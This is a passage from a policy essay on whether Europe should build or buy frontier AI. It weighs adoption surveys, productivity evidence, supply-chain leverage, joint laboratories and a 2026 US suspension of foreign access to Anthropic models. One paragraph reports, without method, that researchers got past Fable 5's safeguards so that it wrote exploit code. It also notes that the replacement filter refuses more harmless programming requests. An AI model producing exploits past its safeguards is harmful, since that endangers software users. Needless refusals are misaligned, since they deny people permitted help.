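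Grimm makes the same case from later history. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost much of the twentieth century trying to replace imports with domestic goods, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing. But South Korea's government also helped its companies learn to make steel, ships and chips, and it is now paying for Korean AI models. Its history supports importing technology, and perhaps also learning to make it.

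Saa-Requejo's strategy has two aims, speed and competition. For speed, Europe would loosen its rules on the use of AI, give large tax deductions to firms that build AI into production, and pool industrial and health data. It would also let member states try different ways of teaching people to work with AI, and compare the results. For competition, it would regulate the sale of models more, requiring suppliers to offer standard connections so that customers can switch easily, and banning exclusive contracts.

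In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, an October 2024 paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens argues that AI developers need more than computers. American developers can sell through companies that already have the customers, as when Microsoft puts AI into its office software and Google puts it into search. Europe has few such outlets, little venture capital and no cloud companies of comparable size. Even with free computing time, a European developer would struggle to earn back the cost of training.

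Martens expects most productivity growth to come from models below the frontier, because firms take years to absorb a new technology. He wants Europe to concentrate on derived models, his term for general models that companies have adapted for tasks such as logistics or marketing.

The slow adoption of new technologies is central to *Europe’s AI strategy must prioritize tech’s diffusion* (Campanella, 2025). In the United States, electricity needed more than 20 years to overtake steam as a source of power in manufacturing, and almost 40 to become the clearly dominant one. Information technology took more than 20 years to pass 1% of the capital stock, the total value of the equipment and buildings that firms use. Campanella would put public money into industry-specific skills and digital infrastructure before frontier research in elite laboratories. He still wants Europe to prepare to invent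 more AI later, while spreading it now, because he fears that in a hostile world AI laggards could lose access to frontier technology.

### How a firm gains from a rented model

Imagine a bank that wants to assess business loans faster. It could work like this:

1. The bank puts the applicant's accounts, its own records of the customer and its lending rules into a form that software can search.
2. For each application, the software finds the relevant documents and sends them to the model with instructions. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the facts arrive with the request.
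3. The model drafts an assessment that refers to the documents.
4. A loan officer checks the draft, corrects it and makes the decision.
5. The bank rearranges the rest of the work to use the time saved, for instance by giving each officer more applications.

Suppose an assessment used to take ten hours, including four for the first draft, and checking the model's draft takes two. The bank saves two hours, worth perhaps $120. At November's prices, one pass through Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.60 for 50,000 tokens of documents and a 5,000-token draft. Even fifty passes would cost only about $30. But the customer may wait as long as before if the credit committee meets only on Thursdays.

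The model's owner supplies only the draft. The bank has to supply the records, the experienced officer and the new routine, which economists call complements because the model is worth much less without them.

Of the things a manufacturer needs besides an AI model, data is often the scarcest. *Industrial AI as the bridge to Europe’s digital future*, an essay by the German industry association ZVEI, describes how factories use AI to predict failures, optimise production and improve quality. To predict when a pump will fail, a manufacturer needs sensors on its pumps and years of readings that it can match to past breakdowns. A small specialised model may make the prediction, while a technician uses a rented general model to work out what to check from the repair logs and manuals. The manufacturer gains when a crew replaces the part before it breaks, which requires a spare in stock and someone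 with the authority to stop the line.

A hospital could use a rented model to draft discharge letters from patients' records. It needs a lawful way to send those records to the supplier, or its own computers to run an open-weight model instead. It also needs a connection to its records system and doctors who read the drafts carefully, because a wrong dose in a fluent letter is easy to miss. If doctors finish their letters an hour earlier, the waiting list will not get shorter unless the hospital uses that time to offer more appointments.

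The main German and French business federations, BDI and MEDEF, concluded from case studies in *AI meets industry* (2025) that the ultimate barrier to adopting AI is people's ability to integrate it, not the technology. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, the EU's plan for adoption, accordingly covers help for small firms and training for workers as well as projects in particular industries.

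### Who keeps the profit

If every bank rents the same model, none of them gains a lasting advantage. Competition will push them to pass the savings on to borrowers through lower charges or quicker decisions. That disappoints the banks' shareholders, but the region still benefits because its borrowers do. The region loses the part of the savings that goes to the model's owner, and the case for using foreign models depends on that part staying small.

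Saa-Requejo expects it to stay small if AI becomes a commodity, a product that many sellers offer at much the same quality. The essay cites the collapsing cost per token as evidence but gives no figures. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents by October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold.

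The price of the best models has fallen by much less than 280-fold. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at its release in March 2023. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, so the output price has fallen by only a third in more than three years. Customers also pay for the long stretches of reasoning that newer models produce before they answer. Even so, a buyer today gets a far better model for the money.

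There are also many suppliers, but far fewer for the most capable models. In 2024 Martens counted more than a dozen new generative models a month and more than a dozen derived models an hour. Any cloud company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, which keeps the price of using one close to the cost of running it. But Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places on the Artificial Analysis index in October, and Grimm doubts for this reason that AI is becoming a commodity. After trying Anthropic's more capable Fable, Grimm found the older Opus 4.8 painful to use even for tasks where it had once seemed helpful.

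The bank example shows how the two sets of prices interact. Suppose the bank could switch to Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which would cost about $5 for the same fifty passes, but Qwen's drafts needed an extra hour of checking, worth $60. The bank would then pay up to $65 for the better model before switching, more than twice the $30 it pays now. If both models were equally good, the owner of the more expensive one could charge no more than $5. If there were no alternative, the owner could charge almost all of the $120 that the bank saves.

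Nobody knows how the gains from AI will be split overall. To work out how large a market would have to be to pay for €1 trillion of AI investment, Martens assumes that AI raises total output by 2.7% and that the digital firms investing in it keep half the gain. On those assumptions, the EU, with an economy of about €18 trillion, would gain nearly €490 billion a year. About €245 billion of that would go to digital firms, many of them American, which explains why some Europeans want to own models. Europe would still keep the other half without having built any.

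A few powerful owners could also take more than the fee. As warnings, Saa-Requejo points to Europe's telephone companies, which carry the data from which American technology companies earn their profits, and to its hotels, which pay up to 30% to a single booking platform. A reader commenting on the essay objected that such platforms had helped small hotels reach customers abroad and fill their rooms. A hotel can gain from the platform and still hand over a large part of that gain.

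The owner of a model may also start competing with its customers. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming tool that competed with Cursor, whose maker was paying to use Anthropic's models. Software companies are the most exposed, because their product is close to what the model produces. A manufacturer like Siemens or a hospital is harder to replace, because a model developer would need factories, machines or wards to compete with them.

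Saa-Requejo argues that European firms can protect themselves by using data that nobody else has and building AI deeply into their products, so that customers find it hard to leave. SAP and Spotify did well this way using technology that other companies controlled. But a firm that builds its product around one AI model may itself find it hard to leave that model's owner. Saa-Requejo therefore calls for a rule requiring standard connections, similar to an EU law that made banks open their systems to rival payment services. Such a rule would make switching easier, but it cannot create another supplier of equal quality.

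### How many firms use AI

Von der Leyen's figures for 2025, 37% of EU businesses and 66% in Finland, appear to come from the European Investment Bank's annual Investment Survey. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found 20% across the EU and about 38% in Finland for the same year. The US Census Bureau's figure for American businesses was about 18% at the end of 2025. The three bodies count different firms and ask different questions.

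| Survey | Firms covered | What counts as use | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Investment Bank | At least 5 employees; larger producers count for more | Using AI in the business | 37% (EU) |
| Eurostat | At least 10 employees; every firm counts equally | Using any of a list of AI technologies, such as text analysis or image recognition | 20% (EU) |
| US Census Bureau | Firms with employees, including the smallest | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | About 18% (US) |

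The weighting probably explains most of the difference between the two European figures. The European Investment Bank weights each firm by its value added, roughly what it contributes to the economy, so large firms count for far more than small ones. Large firms are also much more likely to use AI. Using earlier figures, Campanella put the share below 12% for small EU firms and around 40% for larger ones. Von der Leyen's number is therefore closer to the share of the economy produced by firms that use AI, while Eurostat's is the share of firms that use it.

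Measured adoption also depends on how surveys word their questions. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. When it began to ask about any business function, the share rose almost immediately to about 18%. Comparing that figure with Eurostat's 20% would understate US adoption relative to Europe's, because the Census Bureau includes very small firms and asks only about the past two weeks. The European Investment Bank asks firms in Europe and the US the same question, and in 2025 it found nearly equal shares using AI. On that measure Europe is not behind in adoption, although it is far behind in building models.

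None of these surveys measures how much a firm uses AI. A company where two people use a chatbot for emails counts the same as one that has redesigned its factory around AI. Industry has been slow to start. *Boosting AI adoption in Europe's industries*, by the trade association DigitalEurope, put adoption at just over 10% of manufacturers and utilities when the figure for all EU companies was 14%.

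### The effect on productivity

Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not can't show whether AI raises productivity, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early and would be more productive even without it. Iñaki Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements, with colleagues there and at the European Investment Bank, tried to avoid this problem in a study published in early 2026. They combined the Investment Survey with company accounts for more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States. They matched European firms with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption rates to estimate how exposed each European firm was to AI for reasons unrelated to its own management.

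The study found that using AI raised labour productivity, the output per worker, by about 4% on average. Firms that adopted it did not cut jobs as a result, at least in the short run. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. Firms that also invested in software, data or training gained more, as one would expect if a model is worth little without these complements.

The method works only if AI use by American firms affects a similar European firm solely through that firm's own use of AI. But an American competitor that becomes more efficient may also take sales from the European firm, and a boom in one industry could raise both AI adoption and productivity on both continents. The data also predate the models now on sale, so renting a 2026 frontier model could have a larger effect.

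Even if the 4% figure is right, the gain for the economy as a whole is modest. If firms that produce 37% of Europe's output use AI and each is 4% more productive because of it, total output is about 1.5% higher. Europe would have to use AI much more widely, or much better, to get anything like the gains its leaders talk about.

### Snabe's plan for industrial AI

In a blueprint he gave Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, argues that Europe can still lead in using AI in the physical world, where it has engineering knowledge and industrial data that companies keep private. He accepts that Europe is far behind in building models. The United States has produced 59 of the most advanced models, China 35, and Europe, including the United Kingdom, two, according to data from the blueprint reported in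 Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

The blueprint has ten initiatives. Six are for sectors where Snabe wants AI in use quickly:

- in health, a shift from treating illness to preventing it, with AI supporting doctors;
- in transport, self-driving vehicles and digital systems for rail and aviation;
- in farming and food, an AI "co-farmer" that helps run the whole farm;
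- in advanced manufacturing, European industrial models and agents for design and production, including in small firms;
- in defence and space, AI in operations and a stronger European industry;
- in robotics, a leading position in machines that act in the physical world.

The remaining four concern the underlying technology: European models for particular sectors, control systems that do not tie a company to one supplier, computing powered by clean energy, and a chip design house. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa* describes the aim as enough European capacity to keep a choice of suppliers, without pursuing every part of the industry. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reported that Snabe told the Financial Times Europe should invest in specialised industrial models instead of competing at any price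 with costlier frontier models.

To make this happen, Snabe asks for simpler rules, faster certification of AI models and significant public funding. He also wants companies to share industrial data under standard contracts that settle who has access, who owns the resulting models and how the partners divide the benefits, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag*. Without such contracts, a machine builder has little reason to share its failure records, because a rival might use the resulting model for free. Snabe wants retraining to start before automation spreads, because about 80% of the people who will be working in 2030 already have jobs.

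His most precise target concerns building AI more than using it. He wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from under 5% to 15% by 2030. Mesazhi's *Evropa ka 12-18 muaj kohë për mbetur në garë* calls this modest beside the American share of up to 75%. But capacity is growing elsewhere too, and if the global total grows tenfold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow more than thirtyfold to meet the target.

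Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to gain speed and direction. That is hard to reconcile with Campanella's history, in which countries took decades to absorb a new technology, although a firm can rent an AI model in an afternoon, far faster than it could electrify a factory. The blueprint's own estimate of the benefit also implies a slower process. Under that estimate, AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade in the G7 economies most exposed to it. After ten years, workers there would be 4% to 14% more productive than they would have been without AI.

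Snabe is also chairman of Siemens, which sells automation and software to factories and would gain from much of what he recommends. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reported criticism that his appointment gave influence over policy to companies that had already lobbied to weaken the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* said that the Commission had checked for conflicts of interest and found none, that the post was unpaid, and that he would suspend his seats on Google Cloud's advisory board and the board of the software company C3.ai. The European Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry after complaints from campaign groups.

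His recommendations do not bind the Commission. A public consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and von der Leyen has said the Commission will review progress and set out next steps in March.

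## Positions between building and buying

Snabe wants Europe to concentrate on using AI while keeping enough of its own capacity to choose between suppliers. Several other proposals for a middle course would have Europe keep the ability to build a model in an emergency, control something that frontier developers need, specialise in particular fields, or share the work with other countries.

### Latent capability

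In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue that Europe needs to be able to produce a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to the best foreign ones, but doesn't need a frontier model. They call this ability AI latency. In nuclear strategy, a latent power is a state that has no nuclear weapons but could make them fairly quickly. Their main example is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium.

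One proposal is a coalition of willing countries, because its proponents expect that waiting for all of Europe to agree would fail. To join, a country would need a national laboratory, a strong AI company or something equivalent, with people who can build and adapt open models. France might bring Mistral, Germany its Sovereign Tech Agency, which is good at maintaining software, and Britain an enlarged AI Security Institute or Incubator for AI. These contributions are very unequal, since only Mistral trains large general-purpose models.

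The coalition would then do five things:

1. Run a permanent programme that adapts leading open-weight models and distils them, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Singapore does similar work in its SEA-LION programme, which builds on Llama and Qwen.
2. Invest in datasets and shared computers on its own soil.
3. Develop experts in every stage of the work, from preparing data to safety.
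4. Commit governments to buying some open-source AI and to practising the switch from one supplier to another.
5. Agree in advance what counts as an emergency, such as sudden export restrictions, so that governments do not lose time arguing when one comes.

The nuclear analogy has limits. A bomb built to an old design still works, so a latent nuclear power has a fixed target, but an AI model has to be good enough compared with what competitors are using, and that standard keeps rising. Japan also holds its plutonium already, whereas Europe would need American chips. The US could restrict chips and models at the same time, so Europe would have to buy the chips before a crisis. Ward-Jackson and McBride say that latency would deter as well as protect, but the US has little reason to fear a European model that is worse than its own. A fallback could still make a cut-off less damaging, and therefore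 less useful as a threat.

A hospital that drafts its letters with a rented model would need a replacement within days if it lost access, long before any laboratory could train one. Most users would switch to an existing open-weight model, so practice in switching would probably help them more than the ability to train a model from scratch.

Ward-Jackson and McBride do not estimate the cost. South Korea's programme, with about 1,000 state-supplied chips, suggests training could be fairly cheap. Running the model for everyone would take far more computing power, because demand grows with the number of users, and in an emergency they would all use it at once.

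Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this kind of fallback is inadequate. He argues in *The Moonshot* that if the frontier matters as much as he believes and the United States is as volatile as it seems, a sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". Ward-Jackson replied in *The Future’s Not Set* that this argument risks becoming a case for doing nothing, because Western governments have not shown the political will for such a project since the Second World War.

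Which of them is right depends on how the model is used. Barczentewicz points out in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that even a brief lead may give an attacker an enormous advantage in cybersecurity. A second-best model may not stop an attack that uses the best one. A hospital that uses a model to write letters has no such opponent, and could keep producing them with a model some months old.

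### Where Europe holds a position in the supply chain

Another way to secure access is to control something that American developers need. *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* (Moës, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) divides everything needed for frontier AI into 26 components, which press coverage also calls layers. The study groups them under resources such as electricity, hardware, software, data, and an "enabling environment" that includes talent and finance. The table gives some of the results, as reported in The Innovator's article of the same name.

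| Part of the supply chain | Europe's position |
|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML has about 78% of world revenue |
| Atomic layer deposition, which adds extremely thin films | ASM International has about 55% |
| Wafer bonding, which joins slices of silicon | EV Group has 56% |
| Chip design software | Siemens EDA has about 13% |
| Gases for chip factories | Linde and Air Liquide are important suppliers |
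| GPUs, the main chips for training AI | No considerable share |
| Memory chips | No company comparable to the leaders |
| Ion implanters and wafer handlers | Absent |
| Cloud computing within the EU | Three American companies have about 65% |
| Frontier models | Mistral, which trails on nearly every measure |

Europe's strengths are almost all in the equipment and materials for making chips, several steps away from the AI model. The United States is strong in chips, cloud computing and models, which are much closer to the user. An American company can cut off access to a model in minutes, whereas a chip factory that stops receiving European machines can keep using its old ones. American strength in cloud computing is also a problem for latency, because many European firms would be running their emergency model on an American company's computers.

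### ASML and the threat to withhold its machines

Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) makes the best case for relying on these strengths, an approach it calls "sovereignty through indispensability". It argues that other powers would need Europe's cooperation for some of their own plans, that Europe could retaliate if they cut off supplies, and that they would have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied. The French and Dutch governments have also declared that Europe must remain "indispensable" in AI and computing (Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026)).

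ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. Each machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, then directs it with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. The newest machines cost more than $380 million each. Developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars, and no rival method is close to replacing EUV.

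Withholding ASML's machines would hurt Europe quickly. ASML's revenue was more than €32 billion in 2025, and less than 1% of it came from Europe (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). Three months without sales outside Europe would cost the company about €8 billion. Its suppliers, on which it spent €16 billion in 2024, would suffer too, and most of them are in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. ASML's largest customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, including chips that Europe wants for its own data centres. ASML could put pressure on chipmakers faster by withdrawing the engineers who maintain their machines, but this would also reduce the supply of chips to Europe.

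The United States could retaliate against ASML. The company builds its EUV light source in San Diego, and under the foreign direct product rule the United States claims control over foreign goods made with American technology. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan examined how much influence ASML gave the Dutch government in its negotiations with the United States between 2022 and 2024 over sales of older lithography machines to China. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both countries.

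Some events suggest the Dutch had leverage. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, which an American official called a "down payment", and ASML kept shipping to China for months after the deal. China's share of the company's sales doubled to 29% in 2023. But former officials said the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the licences for those shipments soon after the Americans found out about them. In October 2023 the United States extended the controls to less advanced Dutch machines on its own authority, and the Dutch later adopted the same limits. None of the former American officials said fear of Dutch retaliation had held them back. Most said the Biden administration had valued its alliances.

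This is better evidence than most in the debate, but it comes from a mild dispute between friendly governments. The Dutch do not seem to have threatened to withhold machines from American or Taiwanese chipmakers, so American officials had little to fear. If Europe lost access to frontier AI, it might accept consequences that the Netherlands would not accept in 2023.

However, the United States can escalate in areas unrelated to chips. Van der Lugt (2024) reports in *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* that Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the talks. Dylan concludes that a threat is credible only if the other side cannot replace the product, would lose more than Europe, and could not force Europe to back down by escalating. ASML meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

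A 2025 dispute over the Dutch-based chipmaker Nexperia provides an example of a credible threat. After the Dutch government intervened against the company's Chinese owners, China blocked exports of Nexperia chips that were made in Hamburg but packaged in China. China could hold out longer than Europe's carmakers, which panicked, and the Dutch suspended their intervention.

Bruegel proposes that the Netherlands should not have to face US pressure over export controls alone. These controls are a national power, and Washington prefers to deal with one government at a time. Bruegel suggests that national governments keep the final decision but share information and consult one another, with the Commission giving opinions. That would give the Dutch political support, but ASML would still bear the loss from blocked sales unless other countries agreed to compensate it.

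ASML funds its research from its sales, so holding the position costs governments little. A bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026 could change that by ending ASML's sales of advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers. China accounted for 33% of the company's sales in 2025. Even if the leverage lasts, it works mainly against other governments. It would not stop an American developer from raising its prices or keeping a new model for itself.

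### Specialising in particular fields

A region could also concentrate on AI products for industries it knows well. In *Three openings for Europe in the global AI ecosystem*, Pataki thinks Europeans waste money on cheap versions of ChatGPT in local languages, since ChatGPT already supports 22 of the EU's 24 official languages. Pataki would rather they built specialised models with data European companies already have, such as Novo Nordisk's in medicine or SAP's in business software.

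Specialised models can be very cheap to train. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, cost about $1 million to train by Pataki's figures, a hundredth of the cost of GPT-4. But Google DeepMind built it, so Europe's rivals can build cheap specialised models too.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that China is already formidable in robotics and industrial automation. It recommends focusing on heavily regulated fields, such as health care, transport and telecommunications, where customers care more about security and legal control than about price.

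General models might eventually do the specialists' work as well. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht argues that better AI makes the scarce physical steps more valuable. An AI model may suggest a new drug, but somebody still has to run the trials and build the factory. He advises governments to screen foreign purchases of businesses that do this physical work, because the owners may sell before they realise what their businesses are worth. He warns that the United States has a reason to rebuild these industries at home. Specialisation therefore gives a region income and some bargaining power, but a firm whose product runs on a rented general model would still lose access to that model in a cut-off.

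The other speciality Pataki recommends is AI assurance, which covers testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. Europe has a strong auditing industry, and its companies are gaining experience with AI rules. Pataki puts the world market at about a billion euros and expects hundreds of billions by 2030, which looks very optimistic.

Some demand is appearing. Canada, five other governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, have signed a declaration in Paris that commits the companies to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. Britain and Canada have also renewed a partnership on AI security, and plan to explore staff exchanges and coordinated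 tests of AI models (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*).

A testing industry needs far less capital than a frontier laboratory. It can help a region avoid unsafe products, but it cannot replace a model that the region has lost access to. Cyron and Jitsev's argument that only builders really understand frontier models is also an objection to relying on testers. Britain's AI Security Institute is a partial answer, since it tests frontier models without training any. But it needs access to them, which a developer can refuse unless a law or contract requires it.

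### A shared laboratory

Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so several countries could share the cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint laboratory for what it calls AI bridge powers, countries with substantial AI resources but not enough to reach the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Holger Hoos.

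The cost projections extrapolate from past growth. The cost of the leading training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the cost of the leading computer cluster by a factor of 1.9.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Leading computer cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

These figures exclude researchers' pay, and a laboratory also needs many experiments and failed runs for each successful model. Leicht gives a much higher estimate for staying competitive at the frontier, about $500 billion over four years and 3 million advanced chips. He expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion. His estimate is an educated guess, but it is the better guide to what governments would be taking on because it covers a whole programme rather than one model.

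The blueprint is also optimistic about what the countries already have. It relies on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the Commission is still waiting for final bids. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, and it aims to "call home" many of them. That count includes people who left long ago for American companies, and widely cited researchers may not know how to train a frontier model.

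Under other proposals, countries would share different things. Public AI (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. This public-private laboratory would train open models and give them away as basic infrastructure (Taipei Times, 2025). Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the members but assume for illustration that they would license the models. An open model would be safer for users because nobody could withdraw it, but its makers could not use it to bargain. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* would start with joint research and shared computing. Other middle powers could use Europe's gigafactories in exchange for money and access to their own machines.

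Canada has done the most to put these ideas into practice. In February 2026 it formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany (CityNews, *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together*, 2026). In April the Canadian AI company Cohere announced a merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha, and Canada has since promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere (Global News, *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*). The two governments will also give up to C$150 million and €100 million to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory, which is trying to develop a safer kind of advanced AI (Mondaq, *Key Takeaways From All In 2026*, 2026).

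Canada has also joined EuroHPC, so its researchers and businesses can apply to use Europe's supercomputers. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada was open to adding its planned supercomputer to the network (BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). This is close to the exchange the European Council on Foreign Relations proposed, but far from a joint frontier programme. The promised investment in Cohere roughly equals the blueprint's estimate of the cost of one leading training run in 2026. South Korea's comparison in August placed the main Canadian models below all four of its own.

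The usual objection is that the governments would disagree about what to build, as France and Germany did over Quaero. Abecassis and colleagues want a few central sites and managers who can act without waiting for every member to agree. Leicht would build the laboratory like a private AI company and have each country appoint one senior official to deal with it. Neither design removes the danger of American retaliation. Leicht expects Washington might block the chips, deny the engineers American coding tools, impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. He would threaten to hold back ASML's machines and South Korean memory chips in return, so the project depends on leverage that Dylan found weak. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

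A joint laboratory that reached the frontier would protect its members against losing access to foreign models. If it fell short, they would still have trained staff, datasets and computers, but Abecassis and colleagues concede that only a competitive model would make them less vulnerable.

### Buying access together

Countries could also pool their demand and buy AI built by others. The 26-component study's lead author, Nick Moës, told The Innovator that EU countries should negotiate the price and terms of AI contracts together, perhaps with other middle powers such as Brazil. This would cost little and might save money. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes combining a variety of import deals with some domestic capability below the frontier.

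The nearest step so far came at the G7 summit in June 2026. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. The scheme's immediate purpose was to help them strengthen their cyber defences.

Buyers could offer computing capacity as well as money. Leicht would prefer them to build data centres quickly and rent them to American AI companies, which would promise in return to sell abroad every model they sell at home. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* also recommends such deals. The companies would then have investments to protect, and Leicht expects them to lobby Washington if it tried to cut off their hosts. But Europe is badly placed to offer this. A new data centre waits seven to ten years for a grid connection in Frankfurt,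 Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin, and in 2023 European industry paid 158% more for electricity than American industry did.

A buyers' group also weakens if its members can do better alone. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to prefer their own deals with Washington, so he would start with Canada and as many European countries as would join. Even a united group can bargain only for what the seller is allowed to sell. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks.

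## Whether access to foreign frontier models can be relied on

People who want Europe to build frontier models cite the June suspension as proof that access to foreign models can end overnight. People who would rather buy access expect such losses to be rare and short, and count on switching to another model. A government can order access cut off, and a supplier can end it or offer its strongest models only to selected customers. All three have happened since 2025, and some users had far more warning than others.

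### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that look for weaknesses in software before attackers find them.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe the rule as a licence requirement, meaning Anthropic needed American permission before letting any foreigner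 use the models.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reported that sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error and that requests from other companies' software failed. New sessions ran on the customer's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic's other models kept working.

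On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order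 did not deny foreigners the ability that had caused the alarm.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global reported. Politics may also have influenced it. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

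The dispute ended when Anthropic satisfied the White House by training a new filter and agreeing to work with the government on standards for future models. The filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. European customers therefore regained access to a slightly more restrictive product, on terms that Anthropic had settled with the US government.

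The episode is strong evidence that foreigners can lose access to a frontier model within hours, but it shows little about how much harm that would do. Fable 5 was three days old, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and customers still had the models they had used the week before. An order covering every Anthropic model would have been a much harder test of how well customers could cope.

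The June order may also be a poor guide to how long the next suspension would last. American customers lost service too, and Rozenshtein thought that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If AI companies learn to check nationality, a future order could leave Americans' access intact, and Washington would have less reason to end it quickly. The June order began to change in this direction before it ended. The licence exemption of 26 June applied only to organisations that the government listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

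### Whether the law would stop another order

The legal basis for the June order is doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also cited a provision about military intelligence in countries such as Russia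 and China, although its order covered foreigners from all countries. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Europeans cannot rely on these objections. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same evening, and few courts could have settled the matter within 18 days. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. If the act becomes law, it will greatly weaken the main objection.

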